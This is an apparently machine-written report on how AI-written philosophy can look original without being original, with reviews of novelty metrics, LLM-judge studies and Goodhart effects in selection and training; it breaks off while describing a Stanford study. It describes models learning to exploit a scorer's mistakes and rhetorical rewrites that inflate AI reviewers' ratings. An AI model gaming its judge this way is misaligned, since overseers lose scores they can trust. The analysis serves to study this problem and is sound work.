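# Manufactured novelty in AI-written philosophy

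## What makes a philosophical contribution new

Manufactured novelty is work that looks original to whoever scores it but adds nothing to earlier work. This report concerns philosophy written by AI systems, especially large language models (LLMs), which learn to generate text from a huge body of existing writing. People who want original work from such a system may select its most original-looking output or train it to produce more like it. In either case, the system can score well with little effort by renaming an old position, denying what nearly everyone accepts, or altering a small detail of a known view.

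Philosophers now have a practical reason to ask what makes a contribution new. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running the first *AI Philosophy Competition*, for essays written mostly by an AI system. The judging committee includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, and entries close on 31 October 2026. In *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a short notice on the well-known philosophy blog Leiter Reports, the editor admitted to ambivalence and left readers to decide whether the contest was worth their time. The organisers ask for essays that are "original", which can mean several things.

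A philosophical work is original if it contains a thesis, argument or distinction that earlier work does not contain and that adds something. Its apparent novelty is how new it looks to the person or system scoring it. The score should track originality, but manufactured novelty raises a work's apparent novelty without changing its originality.

### What can be new

The most obvious candidate for a new contribution is a thesis. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros list "knowledge entails safety" among recent theses. This thesis holds that a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it.

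An argument can be new even when it supports no new theory. In 1963 Edmund Gettier attacked the view that knowledge is justified true belief, using cases in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. In a well-known case of this kind, a woman believes it is three o'clock because she sees a clock that reads three. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a decent reason for it, yet most people hesitate to say that she knows the time. Gettier's contribution was his counterexamples, and he offered no new analysis of knowledge to replace the old one.

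Distinctions are less noticeable and often last longer. Clay and Ontiveros mention the distinction between supervenience and grounding. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first. The standard example is the set whose only member is Socrates. The set exists exactly when Socrates does, so the existence of each supervenes on the existence of the other. But the set exists because Socrates does, not the other way around. Someone who has only the concept of supervenience cannot state this asymmetry.

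Another kind of contribution applies a known idea to a subject where nobody had tried it. In 2020, Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer did this with "effective justice". They took the idea behind effective altruism, that people should do as much good as they can with limited resources, and asked what its counterpart would be for promoting justice. A successful application usually ends in a thesis about the new subject, and that thesis is the place to look for originality.

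### New to the author and new to history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her comparison is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare made it first.

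The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives an example from philosophy. A beginning student comes up with the idea that free will is compatible with determinism, the doctrine that earlier events fix every later one. She may have been creative, but philosophers have defended such "compatibilist" theories for millennia, so a journal would have no reason to publish hers as a discovery.

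The psychological sense is hard to apply to a language model. Boden would hesitate over the girl if an adult had been feeding her the key ideas in conversation, and a model's training text contains the famous positions of philosophy many times over. This is an inference from how developers build the models, but it suggests that anyone will rarely be able to establish that a model came up with an idea independently. The historical sense is therefore the one that matters for originality. Boden's proviso "so far as we know" still applies, because a judgment that an idea is new depends on how thoroughly someone has searched earlier work.

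A new contribution is not necessarily a good one. Kant remarked that there can be "original nonsense", and the definition of creativity that most psychologists use requires value as well as novelty. Some philosophers dispute the value requirement. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describe an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too fast to serve even its maker's purpose, and they hold that it may still be creative. Their disagreement is about the word "creative", and it does not make novelty a sufficient reason to read a philosophy paper. The thesis that the number 17 is morally better than the number 19 has probably never had a defender, but the first person to defend it would add nothing to philosophy. Conversely, a clear exposition of Hume may contain nothing new and still help its readers a great deal.

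Value is much the harder of the two to define. Boden thinks that many arguments about creativity are really disagreements about value, because standards are hard to state and vary between groups and over time. She finds this even in science, where nobody has precisely defined the "elegance" of a theory.

### Few outside checks

Philosophers mostly have no test comparable to an engineer's seeing whether a newly designed bridge stands. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual when it has no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. This definition covers most philosophical issues but excludes the Riemann hypothesis, despite its difficulty, because mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

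*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes how philosophers adjust theories and intuitions to fit each other. Someone might test an analysis of knowledge on a Gettier case, or test the theory that the right act is whatever maximises net pleasure on a trolley problem, where saving several people means causing the death of one. If theory and intuition clash, the philosopher may revise either. The aim is a "reflective equilibrium" between them, and two careful people can reach different ones. Carlsmith also allows that parts of philosophy, particularly ethics, may have no answer that every rational being would converge on.

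Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, says that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and that the same theories keep coming back after they have supposedly been refuted. His example is functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they consist of. Several commenters objected that functionalism had never gone away. One attributed the persistent disagreement to a selection effect, since questions leave philosophy when they are answered, as the question of whether matter consists of atoms did. Another, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, said that philosophers do accumulate results, namely knowledge of which arguments fail and why.

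These replies seriously weaken Kaufman's claim that philosophy never settles anything, but they are less helpful to someone grading a new essay. The examiner has to judge it now, without an answer key, so it doesn't help if physics takes over the essay's question two centuries later. Cooper and colleagues propose a partial solution, which is to grade arguments rather than conclusions. Nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true, but if its defender has limited the theory to finite cases, people on both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness doesn't apply. The researchers collected 951 critiques of philosophical and other positions, with human ratings based on this principle, though they concede that some subjectivity remains.

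### Why people expect new ideas from AI

Clay and Ontiveros's case for optimism starts from how people get new thoughts. Often they relate two concepts that nobody had put together, as with effective justice. A philosopher has limited memory and time, so she tries few of the possible pairings. A tool that mapped how philosophical propositions bear on one another could try far more, and could also trace the consequences of a position until it reached a counterexample. The philosopher would then select and refine. In the thread under Kaufman's piece, Jimenez-Cordero argues similarly that much analytic philosophy consists of taking a view, constructing a variant and seeing which objections the variant survives, and that AI should excel at such combinatorial work.

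In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy needs almost no experiments, so laboratory work would not slow it down. The blogger also argues that humans know many things they cannot verify, even though evolution never selected them for philosophical skill. If blind selection for reproduction produced that ability, deliberate effort might produce more of it. The blogger sees about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

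Actual cases are more modest so far. In February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill described his "saturation view" to the interviewer Rob Wiblin. This new theory in population ethics holds that variety has value in itself and that further copies of the same kind of life add less and less. He says ChatGPT Pro helped him enormously in formalising it, including with mathematics beyond his training. This is strong testimony to its usefulness as an assistant, but he does not report that it found the thesis. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* is more doubtful, and expects that the unaided LLM systems foreseeable at the time of writing will not produce philosophy of sufficient quality and novelty.

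Boden wrote that a computer could produce novel combinations "till kingdom come", but she saw that the difficulty would be telling which of them had a point. Once ideas are easy to generate, most of the work falls to the person or system that chooses among them.

### Scores, selection and training

Nobody can measure originality directly, so people who want to choose texts for their originality need a measurable proxy. Readers of philosophy often use proxies. For example, one argument in Daily Nous' *Large language models (LLMs)* collection treats expert human authorship as a proxy for value, because it is evidence that the view in a text deserves thought.

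A proxy tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Exam results, for example, are a fair guide to what pupils have learned until a school's funding depends on them and teachers start drilling for the exam.

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score or compare texts. It is fast and cheap enough to read thousands of essays, too many for a committee of philosophers. Its verdict is still a proxy, and a wrong verdict can look competent. Cooper and colleagues give an example involving an argument that claims to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that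 premise only reports what the aunt believes. The better target is the premise that all her beliefs are true. On a scale from 0 to 1, three human raters gave the weak critique 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, gave it 0.9, with fluent reasons. This was among that model's largest errors on the dataset, so it does not show how often judges fail, and newer models may well avoid it.

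The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n selection, which means generating n candidates, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model. But a larger n gives more chances for a candidate to win because the judge overrated it. Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem while building their dataset. They searched a large batch of machine-written critiques for the ones their best judges rated highly, and only some of those deserved the rating.

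In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a judge or other scorer gives each one a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the highly rewarded ones more probable. The model can therefore learn to produce whatever the scorer mistakes for originality. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a similar process on a large scale, in which philosophers grade AIs for competence, the improved AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on judges being able to recognise philosophy that is better than their own, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is generally possible but does not take for granted.

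### Three kinds of false novelty

If novelty is measured by how new a text looks, there are at least three easy ways to increase it. The examples that follow are invented.

A relabeled position is an existing view restated in new terms and presented as new. An example is the claim that "A choice is free when it is motivationally transparent, that is, when it flows from the agent's own desires and nothing outside her obstructs it." Without the coined phrase, this is the compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume. The fault lies in presenting the view as new, since an honest author could use the same wording while saying whose view it was and claiming credit for the phrasing at most. It is usually much harder than in this example to tell whether two wordings express the same position.

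A contrarian claim is a thesis chosen because it denies what most people in a field accept, rather than because the evidence favours it. An example is the claim that nobody has ever had the slightest reason to keep a promise. Honest dissent can sound just as strange. Gettier contradicted an analysis that many philosophers took for granted, but he supported his objection with cases that would have been just as convincing if everyone had agreed with him, whereas a contrarian claim loses its appeal once most people accept it. An AI system doesn't need a taste for provocation to produce contrarian claims, because selecting outputs by a score that rises with surprise is enough to favour them.

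A trivial variant differs from a known view in a detail that settles no further question, such as "Knowledge is justified true belief that the person has held for at least one second." This definition may be new, in which case a search for earlier versions would not expose it. But once the woman in front of the stopped clock has held her belief for a second, the theory still says that she knows the time. The safety condition is an addition of about the same length, but it is a genuine refinement because it changes the verdict. She could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong, so she does not know the time.

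## How originality is scored and what the scores miss

Scoring a text for originality means comparing it with earlier work, either directly or from a judge's memory. An unoriginal text can score well when the comparison misses the relevant earlier work or when the score depends on something other than newness. Researchers have tried most of the methods below on computer science papers, so anything these trials suggest about philosophy is an inference.

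### Distance to the nearest earlier text

The cheapest method needs only the new text and a collection of earlier ones. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and texts with similar content usually get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists point in the same direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The novelty score is the distance to the closest earlier text:

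novelty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any earlier text)

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a new essay on free will has the embedding (3, 4), and the collection contains a compatibilist essay at (4, 3) and an essay on punishment at (5, 0). Each vector has length 5, so the new essay's similarity to the first is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the second is (3×5 + 4×0)/25 = 0.60. The novelty score is 1 minus the higher similarity, or 0.04. Now suppose the author replaces "free" with "motivationally transparent" throughout and renames the other key terms. If this moves the essay to (0, 5), the similarities drop to 0.60 and 0, and the novelty score rises tenfold to 0.40, even though the thesis is the same.

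A trivial variant should do badly on this score because it repeats nearly everything in the original. Many contrarian claims should do badly too. For example, the claim that nobody has any reason to keep a promise shares its subject and most of its vocabulary with the view it denies. But distance measures only how much a text differs from earlier ones, so an essay on whether 17 is morally better than 19 would score very well.

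### Testing the scores against axioms

Real embeddings may move much less than this when an author changes the wording. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found a way to check this without knowing how novel any paper really is. They change the collection of earlier papers and see whether the score moves in the right direction. They propose three axioms:

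- Redundancy: the score must fall when the collection covers more of the paper's content.
- Relevance: the score must rise when the collection has less to do with the paper.
- Temporality: the score must fall when the collection comes from a later period, because by then other people have published more of the same ideas.

Liu and Zhai applied these axioms to ten scoring systems, using 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research. For four of the systems, the table gives the percentage of papers on which the score moved as the axioms require. One is a nearest-text distance score. NovaScore uses an LLM to split a paper into small claims and checks whether the earlier papers imply each one. The AI Scientist judge, which they ran on only three topics, is an LLM that searches the literature and gives a verdict. RAG-Novelty has an LLM read the paper along with information about related papers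 and score it from 1 to 10.

| Change to the collection | Nearest-text distance | NovaScore | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100 | 73 | 70 | 28 |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 99 | 49 | 73 | 26 |
| Plant a quarter of its claims in separate papers | 66 | 43 | 50 | 24 |
| Substitute papers from a distant field | 100 | 46 | 89 | 29 |
| Substitute later papers for the newest earlier ones | 42 | 31 | 40 | 17 |

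An unchanged score counts as a failure, which explains many of the lowest figures. For example, RAG-Novelty's score did not change on more than half of the papers.

The distance score handled ordinary paraphrase far better than the invented example suggests. But the test measures only whether the score falls, and a small fall may not be enough to identify a copy. The score did noticeably worse when Liu and Zhai scattered a paper's claims, because no single earlier paper then looked much like the new one.

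Real predecessors were even harder to detect. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. When they added the named work to the collection, the distance score fell in only 25 per cent of cases and stayed the same in the rest, because some other paper was nearer. The named work was typically about the eighth nearest, so a score based on the nearest twenty papers would have included it more than half the time. NovaScore fell in 24 per cent of cases but rose just as often, so the falls were probably noise.

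Something similar probably happens in philosophy. The nearest neighbour of a new compatibilist essay is likely to be another recent essay on free will, even if the thesis comes from Hume. The age of the earlier work may make this worse. No system reliably gave a paper a lower score against later literature than against the newest earlier work, and the distance score often rose when a paper was compared with work published after it. Liu and Zhai suspect that the scores depend on the era of a collection rather than its content. If so, a thesis written in eighteenth-century prose will look more distant from a new essay than it is.

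One LLM system, OpenNovelty, did well. It writes an assessment and cites evidence for it, and it correctly identified the planted earlier work in every case of exact copying, at least 96 per cent of paraphrases and about three quarters of cases with scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. This is good evidence that an LLM can find prior work when it compares contributions one at a time with texts it can consult. But each collection held only one or two thousand papers, and Liu and Zhai expect every system to do worse on the full literature.

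Claim-by-claim comparison can also be too harsh. Liu and Zhai point out that combining known claims into a coherent whole can itself be a contribution. A philosopher might derive a surprising conclusion from four familiar premises, and a scorer that checked the premises one by one would find almost nothing new in the paper.

### Rarity of claims and structure

A scorer can also ask how common an argument is rather than how close it comes to one earlier text. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, built a method of this kind for student essays. An LLM first extracts each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals. The method then finds the five most similar claims in the collection for every claim and computes:

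claim rarity = 1 − (average cosine similarity to the five nearest claims)

If those five similarities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, their average is 0.8 and the claim's rarity is 0.2. An essay's claim rarity is the average rarity of its claims. Evidence is scored the same way.

Structural rarity measures how unusual the shape of an essay's argument is, whatever the essay is about. It uses twelve features, such as the number of reasons per claim and whether the author answers any objections. The method compresses these features to three dimensions, estimates the density of essays with a similar shape, and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so an unusual shape gets a high score. A fourth component rewards depth, mainly by counting the objections the author raises and answers. The final score is the average of all four components, multiplied by an LLM's 0-to-1 rating of the essay's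 logic.

Inoshita and colleagues multiply by the logic rating to keep badly reasoned essays from scoring well, but bad reasoning can raise the score of an unoriginal essay. They standardise the components first, so an average essay gets 0 and an unoriginal one gets a negative number. If that number is −1, the essay stays at −1 with perfect logic but rises to −0.1 with a logic rating of 0.1.

The researchers scored 1,375 essays by school students and 1,000 by AI systems, all on either car-free cities or the US Electoral College. Average claim rarity was 0.170 for the students and 0.037 for the AI systems, while structural rarity was almost the same (4.99 and 4.80). Many of the AI essays came from older models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which had student essays as examples to imitate, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. The researchers found a correlation of −0.67 between logic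 ratings and claim rarity. They read this as a trade-off between quality and originality, but much of the correlation may come from the difference between the two groups, since the AI essays had nearly perfect logic ratings and very common claims.

Contrarian claims have an advantage here because they tend to have few close neighbours. Hardly anyone says, for example, that nobody has ever had any reason to keep a promise. The logic rating offers some protection, but a bizarre thesis can follow logically from bizarre premises. A new argument for a popular conclusion gets little credit for the conclusion, so it has to score higher elsewhere to compensate.

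Rarity also depends on which essays are in the collection. In a class where everyone else defines freedom as the ability to do otherwise, a student who repeats Hobbes will look original. With collections of 30 to 50 essays, about the size of a class, structural rankings correlated at only about 0.5 with those from the full data. Scores also depended on the choice of LLM. When Inoshita and colleagues ran the method with three models, the final scores had an average correlation of 0.465 between models.

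### Ratings by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read the argument, which should help it recognise an old thesis in new words, but it can also ignore the information it is given about related work. RAG-Novelty's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with conference reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced the information about related papers with information meant for a different, randomly chosen paper, the correlation was still 0.68. They concluded that the model was mostly reacting to the title and abstract.

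*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested LLM judges on research questions, which are easier to assess than whole papers because there is no method or result to evaluate. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent, well-cited computer science papers. The researchers used LLMs to identify the earlier works that most influenced each paper and the gaps in those works that its authors tried to fill. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote out the questions that each paper addressed. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 50 and agreed in every case that the paper addressed the question.

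Six models read the same earlier works, and each wrote five questions per case. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for non-obviousness, originality and how well they addressed a gap. In standalone judging, the judge saw one question at a time. In comparative judging, it saw the reference question and the model's five questions together. A model won if its best question scored higher than the reference, which favors the models because each had five chances to beat a single question.

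GPT-5.5 had the highest win rates of the six. The table shows them as percentages, and the last two columns count only the wins that both judges gave it.

| | Gemini, standalone | Gemini, comparative | DeepSeek, standalone | DeepSeek, comparative | Both, standalone | Both, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-obviousness | 44.5 | 79.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.2 | 49.1 |
| Originality | 56.1 | 74.0 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 38.4 | 46.0 |
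| Addressing a gap | 64.8 | 88.9 | 74.5 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 63.4 |

Many of the remaining standalone cases were ties, because the judges gave high marks to nearly everything. Sinhahajari and colleagues say that comparative judging amplified the preference for the models' questions. This is clearly true of Gemini's judgments, but with DeepSeek as judge, GPT-5.5's win rate rose only on non-obviousness and fell slightly on the other two measures. The effect of the format therefore seems to depend on the judge.

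Two experts then compared GPT-5.5's best question with the reference in 50 cases, judging only non-obviousness and not knowing which was which. One expert preferred the reference in 78 per cent of cases and the other in 56 per cent, whereas Gemini preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82 per cent of the same cases and DeepSeek in 52 per cent. The experts agreed with each other in 60 per cent of cases, but neither expert agreed with either LLM in more than 40 per cent.

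A preference for human prose can't explain the experts' choices, because Gemini worded the reference questions. Gemini wasn't favouring its own wording either, since it chose GPT-5.5's questions over the ones it had worded. The experts may have recognised some questions from well-known papers, which could have swayed them either way. The sample was also small, with fifty cases and two experts, but the disagreement is too large to dismiss as a few close calls.

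According to the experts, many of GPT-5.5's questions seemed to address a research gap but were small changes to one of the background papers. The researchers therefore had the LLM judges rate how closely each question stuck to a single source, from 0 (broadest) to 3 (narrowest). In standalone judging, the reference questions averaged 0.47 and GPT-5.5's averaged 1.17, even though the researchers counted only the broadest of its five questions in each case. So the judges could detect narrowness when asked about it, but did not lower their novelty scores for it.

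Sinhahajari and colleagues go further and say that narrowness strongly correlates with the experts' verdicts, but the evidence for that is weaker. In the 50 cases, the first expert found the broader question less obvious 72 or 76 per cent of the time, depending on which LLM rated breadth. But this expert and the LLMs all chose the reference question in most cases, so they would have agreed about 65 or 71 per cent of the time by chance. For the second expert, the agreement was 46 or 50 per cent, slightly below chance. Narrowness may well explain the experts' general impression, but it poorly predicts which question they will prefer in a given case.

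Changing the prompt gave stronger evidence that the judges were rewarding the wrong thing. When the researchers removed some restrictions from the prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its questions became as broad as the reference questions. The Gemini judge then rated them less novel, with originality falling from 2.39 to 1.90 and non-obviousness from 1.81 to 1.46. A philosopher who asked an LLM judge for the most original of several essays might similarly get the one with the most specific amendment to a known theory, whether or not the amendment settled anything.

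Embedding distance does not solve this problem. The reference questions were on average slightly closer to the background papers than the models' questions were, so the models' narrower questions would have scored as more novel. With one embedding model and a single background paper, the average similarity was 0.612 for the reference questions and 0.590 for GPT-5.5's questions.

### Papers that announce their novelty

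An LLM judge may also accept an author's claim that a work is original. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) examined 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework 2021, the national assessment of university research. They listed 282 three-word phrases that usually signal a claim of novelty, such as "a novel approach" and "the first time". Three ChatGPT models scored the articles from their titles and abstracts alone, on the official scale of one to four stars.

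About 17.5 per cent of the abstracts contained at least one of the phrases. These abstracts scored higher on average in all four broad subject panels, by between 0.080 points in health and life sciences and 0.106 in the social sciences. The differences were small and mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with the phrases scored 0.116 points higher for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. The pattern was weaker in the arts and humanities, the panel that includes philosophy, where they scored 0.074 points higher for originality, 0.053 for significance and 0.037 for rigour.

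This does not prove that the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers who write that they are the first to do something often are, and a good judge should give them credit for it. Longer abstracts also have more room for such phrases and may get higher scores for other reasons. Kousha and Thelwall also could not compare ChatGPT's scores with the experts' for each article, because the assessors had deleted the individual scores, leaving only departmental averages.

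Experiments can separate the effect of a paper's wording from that of its research. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rewrite each of 120 papers from a leading machine-learning conference to present its novelty more assertively or more cautiously. They told the models not to change the methods or findings. Five LLM reviewers then rated the versions on a ten-point scale. On average, assertive versions scored 0.187 points higher than the originals, and cautious versions scored 0.353 points lower. The share of ratings that favoured acceptance was 12 percentage points higher for assertive versions than for cautious ones.

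The choice between assertive and cautious wording affected the ratings for contribution and soundness more than those for presentation. Good presentation deserves some credit, and an assertive version may make the contribution easier to find. Li and colleagues also used a stricter prompt to tell reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. Ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between assertive and cautious versions remained. The experiment's main weakness is that automatic checks covered things like citations and equations but not the meaning of every sentence, so some rewrites may have changed the content a little.

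Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, likewise found that rewording only the abstract could raise AI reviewers' ratings. Kousha and Thelwall cite two more 2026 experiments with similar results, by Kaneko on 640 manuscripts and by Yang and colleagues on more than 500. Together these experiments make wording more likely to explain some of the difference in the British data, though nearly all used papers in machine learning and related fields.

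A judge that responds to claims of novelty may still not favor work that is novel. In a small study by Machado, which Kousha and Thelwall also cite, human assessors of 139 Austrian grant proposals were more likely to fund those that reviewers had rated as novel. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, showed no such preference when it compared the proposals in pairs.

If LLM judges treat philosophy the same way, they will favor authors who relabel existing positions. An author who writes "Freedom is motivational transparency, a concept that philosophers have overlooked" would probably score higher than one who writes "this paper restates Hume's compatibilism in more convenient terms," even though the second author is being honest.

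### Ratings by experts

Experts know the literature and can say why a supposedly new idea isn't new. The reviewers behind Liu and Zhai's 197 cases did this by naming the earlier work. A small amendment to a familiar theory is also unlikely to impress a specialist who has read many like it. A relabeled position is more likely to seem original, especially if it comes from a tradition or century the expert doesn't read.

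An expert's novelty rating may also reflect other qualities of a paper. In 2022 and 2023, the machine-learning conference ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately from overall quality. Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each novelty measure, keeping only papers on which reviewers largely agreed. The high or low rating matched the decision to accept or reject the paper 93.5 per cent of the time for technical novelty and 97 per cent for empirical novelty. Among accepted papers alone, no automatic score, including RAG-Novelty's, correlated reliably with the reviewers' novelty ratings.

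Novelty ratings may match acceptance decisions because reviewers call a paper novel when they like it, or because the conference accepts papers for their novelty. Using only extreme cases also makes the match look closer than it would be for ordinary papers. In any case, a machine that predicts these ratings may only have learned to recognise papers that reviewers like.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025) reports a yearly test in which philosophers scored answers from human experts and an AI system without being told who wrote them. In 2025 the AI system averaged 4.35 overall and the experts 3.91. The AI system also scored higher on clarity (4.6 to 4.2) and depth (4.1 to 3.7). The philosophers had become more critical of the idea that AI could really think, so enthusiasm for AI is unlikely to explain its higher scores.

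These scores are good evidence that philosophers can find AI answers clearer and deeper than those of human experts, but much weaker evidence of originality, because the best answer to a philosophical question may be a clear account of someone else's view. To test originality, researchers would have to ask raters whether they knew of an earlier work with the same thesis or argument, and give them time to look for one. The AI Philosophy Competition has no results yet that might help.

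## Selecting the ideas rated most original

The highest-rated essay in a large batch is usually more original than average, but the judge has usually overrated it. How much of its score reflects originality depends on the size and source of the judge's errors.

### The best of 200

Suppose a model writes 200 essays, and let 0 stand for the originality of its average essay. A judge gives each essay

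score = true originality + error

where the error is pure luck. Let originality and error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning essay scores about 2.75 × 1.41 = 3.9.

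Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the part of such a score that is real. When both averages are zero, it comes down to this:

expected originality = score × variance of originality / (variance of originality + variance of error)

In the example the fraction is 1/2, so about 1.9 points of the winner's score come from originality and the rest from the judge's error. With a worse judge, whose error has a variance of 4, the winner scores about 6.1, but the fraction drops to 1/5 and only about 1.2 points come from originality. The worse judge's winner therefore scores much higher despite being less original. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger batches.

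| Essays | Originality, perfect judge | Score, error variance 1 | Originality, error variance 1 | Score, error variance 4 | Originality, error variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 6.14 | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The bad judge's choice is still clearly better than an essay picked at random, which has an expected originality of 0. A larger batch always improves the choice further, but slowly. A perfect judge choosing from ten essays finds a more original one than the bad judge finds among a thousand, so money can be better spent on judging than on more essays.

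*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of loss regressional Goodhart, a term it takes from Manheim and Garrabrant, and compares it to picking basketball players by height alone. It seems the easiest kind to correct, because someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Suppose true originality has mean 0 and variance 1, and a judge gives 3 points to an essay on free will, where its error variance is 1, and 4 points to an essay on medieval logic, where its error variance is 4. The discounted scores are 1.5 and 0.8, so the essay on free will is more likely to be the more original. In philosophy, it is hard to find out how noisy the judge is, because nobody has true originality scores to compare its scores with.

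### When more selection does harm

Normally distributed errors are almost never enormous, but a judge of prose may sometimes make enormous ones, and then choosing from more essays can produce a less original winner. Suppose a judge measures originality perfectly in 99 essays out of 100 but adds ten points to the other one because a turn of phrase fools the judge. A batch of ten usually contains no such essay, and the winner's average originality is about 1.39. A batch of 200 usually contains at least one, which outscores every essay the judge scored correctly, and the winner's average originality falls to about 0.83.

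An error has a heavy tail when very large values are much more common than in a normal distribution. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law, where huge values become rare only slowly, the score can become negatively correlated with the goal, and stopping selection may then be critical. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the error's tail with the goal's. If the goal has the heavier tail, selection remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

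For philosophy, the question is whether extremely original essays are more common than extreme mistakes by the judge. Gettier's short paper mattered more than thousands of longer ones, which suggests that originality may have a heavy tail across human philosophy as a whole, but this is weak evidence about 200 drafts from one model. Opus 4's rating of the weak Aunt Dahlia critique shows that large mistakes happen, but not how often.

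Errors can also do harm without a heavy tail if they depend on something else that readers care about. Suppose the error of the earlier judge, with its variance of 4, comes entirely from how the judge treats an essay's reasoning. The judge adds two points for every standard deviation by which the reasoning is worse than average and subtracts two for every standard deviation by which it is better. If soundness and originality are unrelated, the top-rated essay of 200 still scores about 6.1 and has about 1.2 points of real originality. But the other 4.9 points now come from bad reasoning, and the essay's soundness is about 2.5 standard deviations below average. Anyone who cares equally about originality and soundness would do better to pick an essay at random.

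A judge could behave like this without preferring bad arguments. Claims with good reasons behind them tend to have defenders already, so a disproportionate number of the claims that look most surprising will lack good reasons.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied what happens when the error depends on the goal. They found that the dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if neither has a heavy tail. They also constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error in which too much selection reduces the goal. The soundness example is compatible with this because its judge is a bad guide to an essay's overall merit from the start, not only among the highest scores.

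Gao and colleagues saw reversals of this kind in their 2022 experiments, where the reward they used as the true standard did not always rise with the proxy. They point out that the simple kind of noise in their formula could not have caused this.

### The Stanford study of research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto of Stanford asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, wrote proposals on the same seven topics. It drafted thousands per topic, and about 200 remained after the Stanford team removed near-duplicates. The model then ranked these by comparing them in pairs over five rounds, and the team submitted the top-ranked ones to experts.

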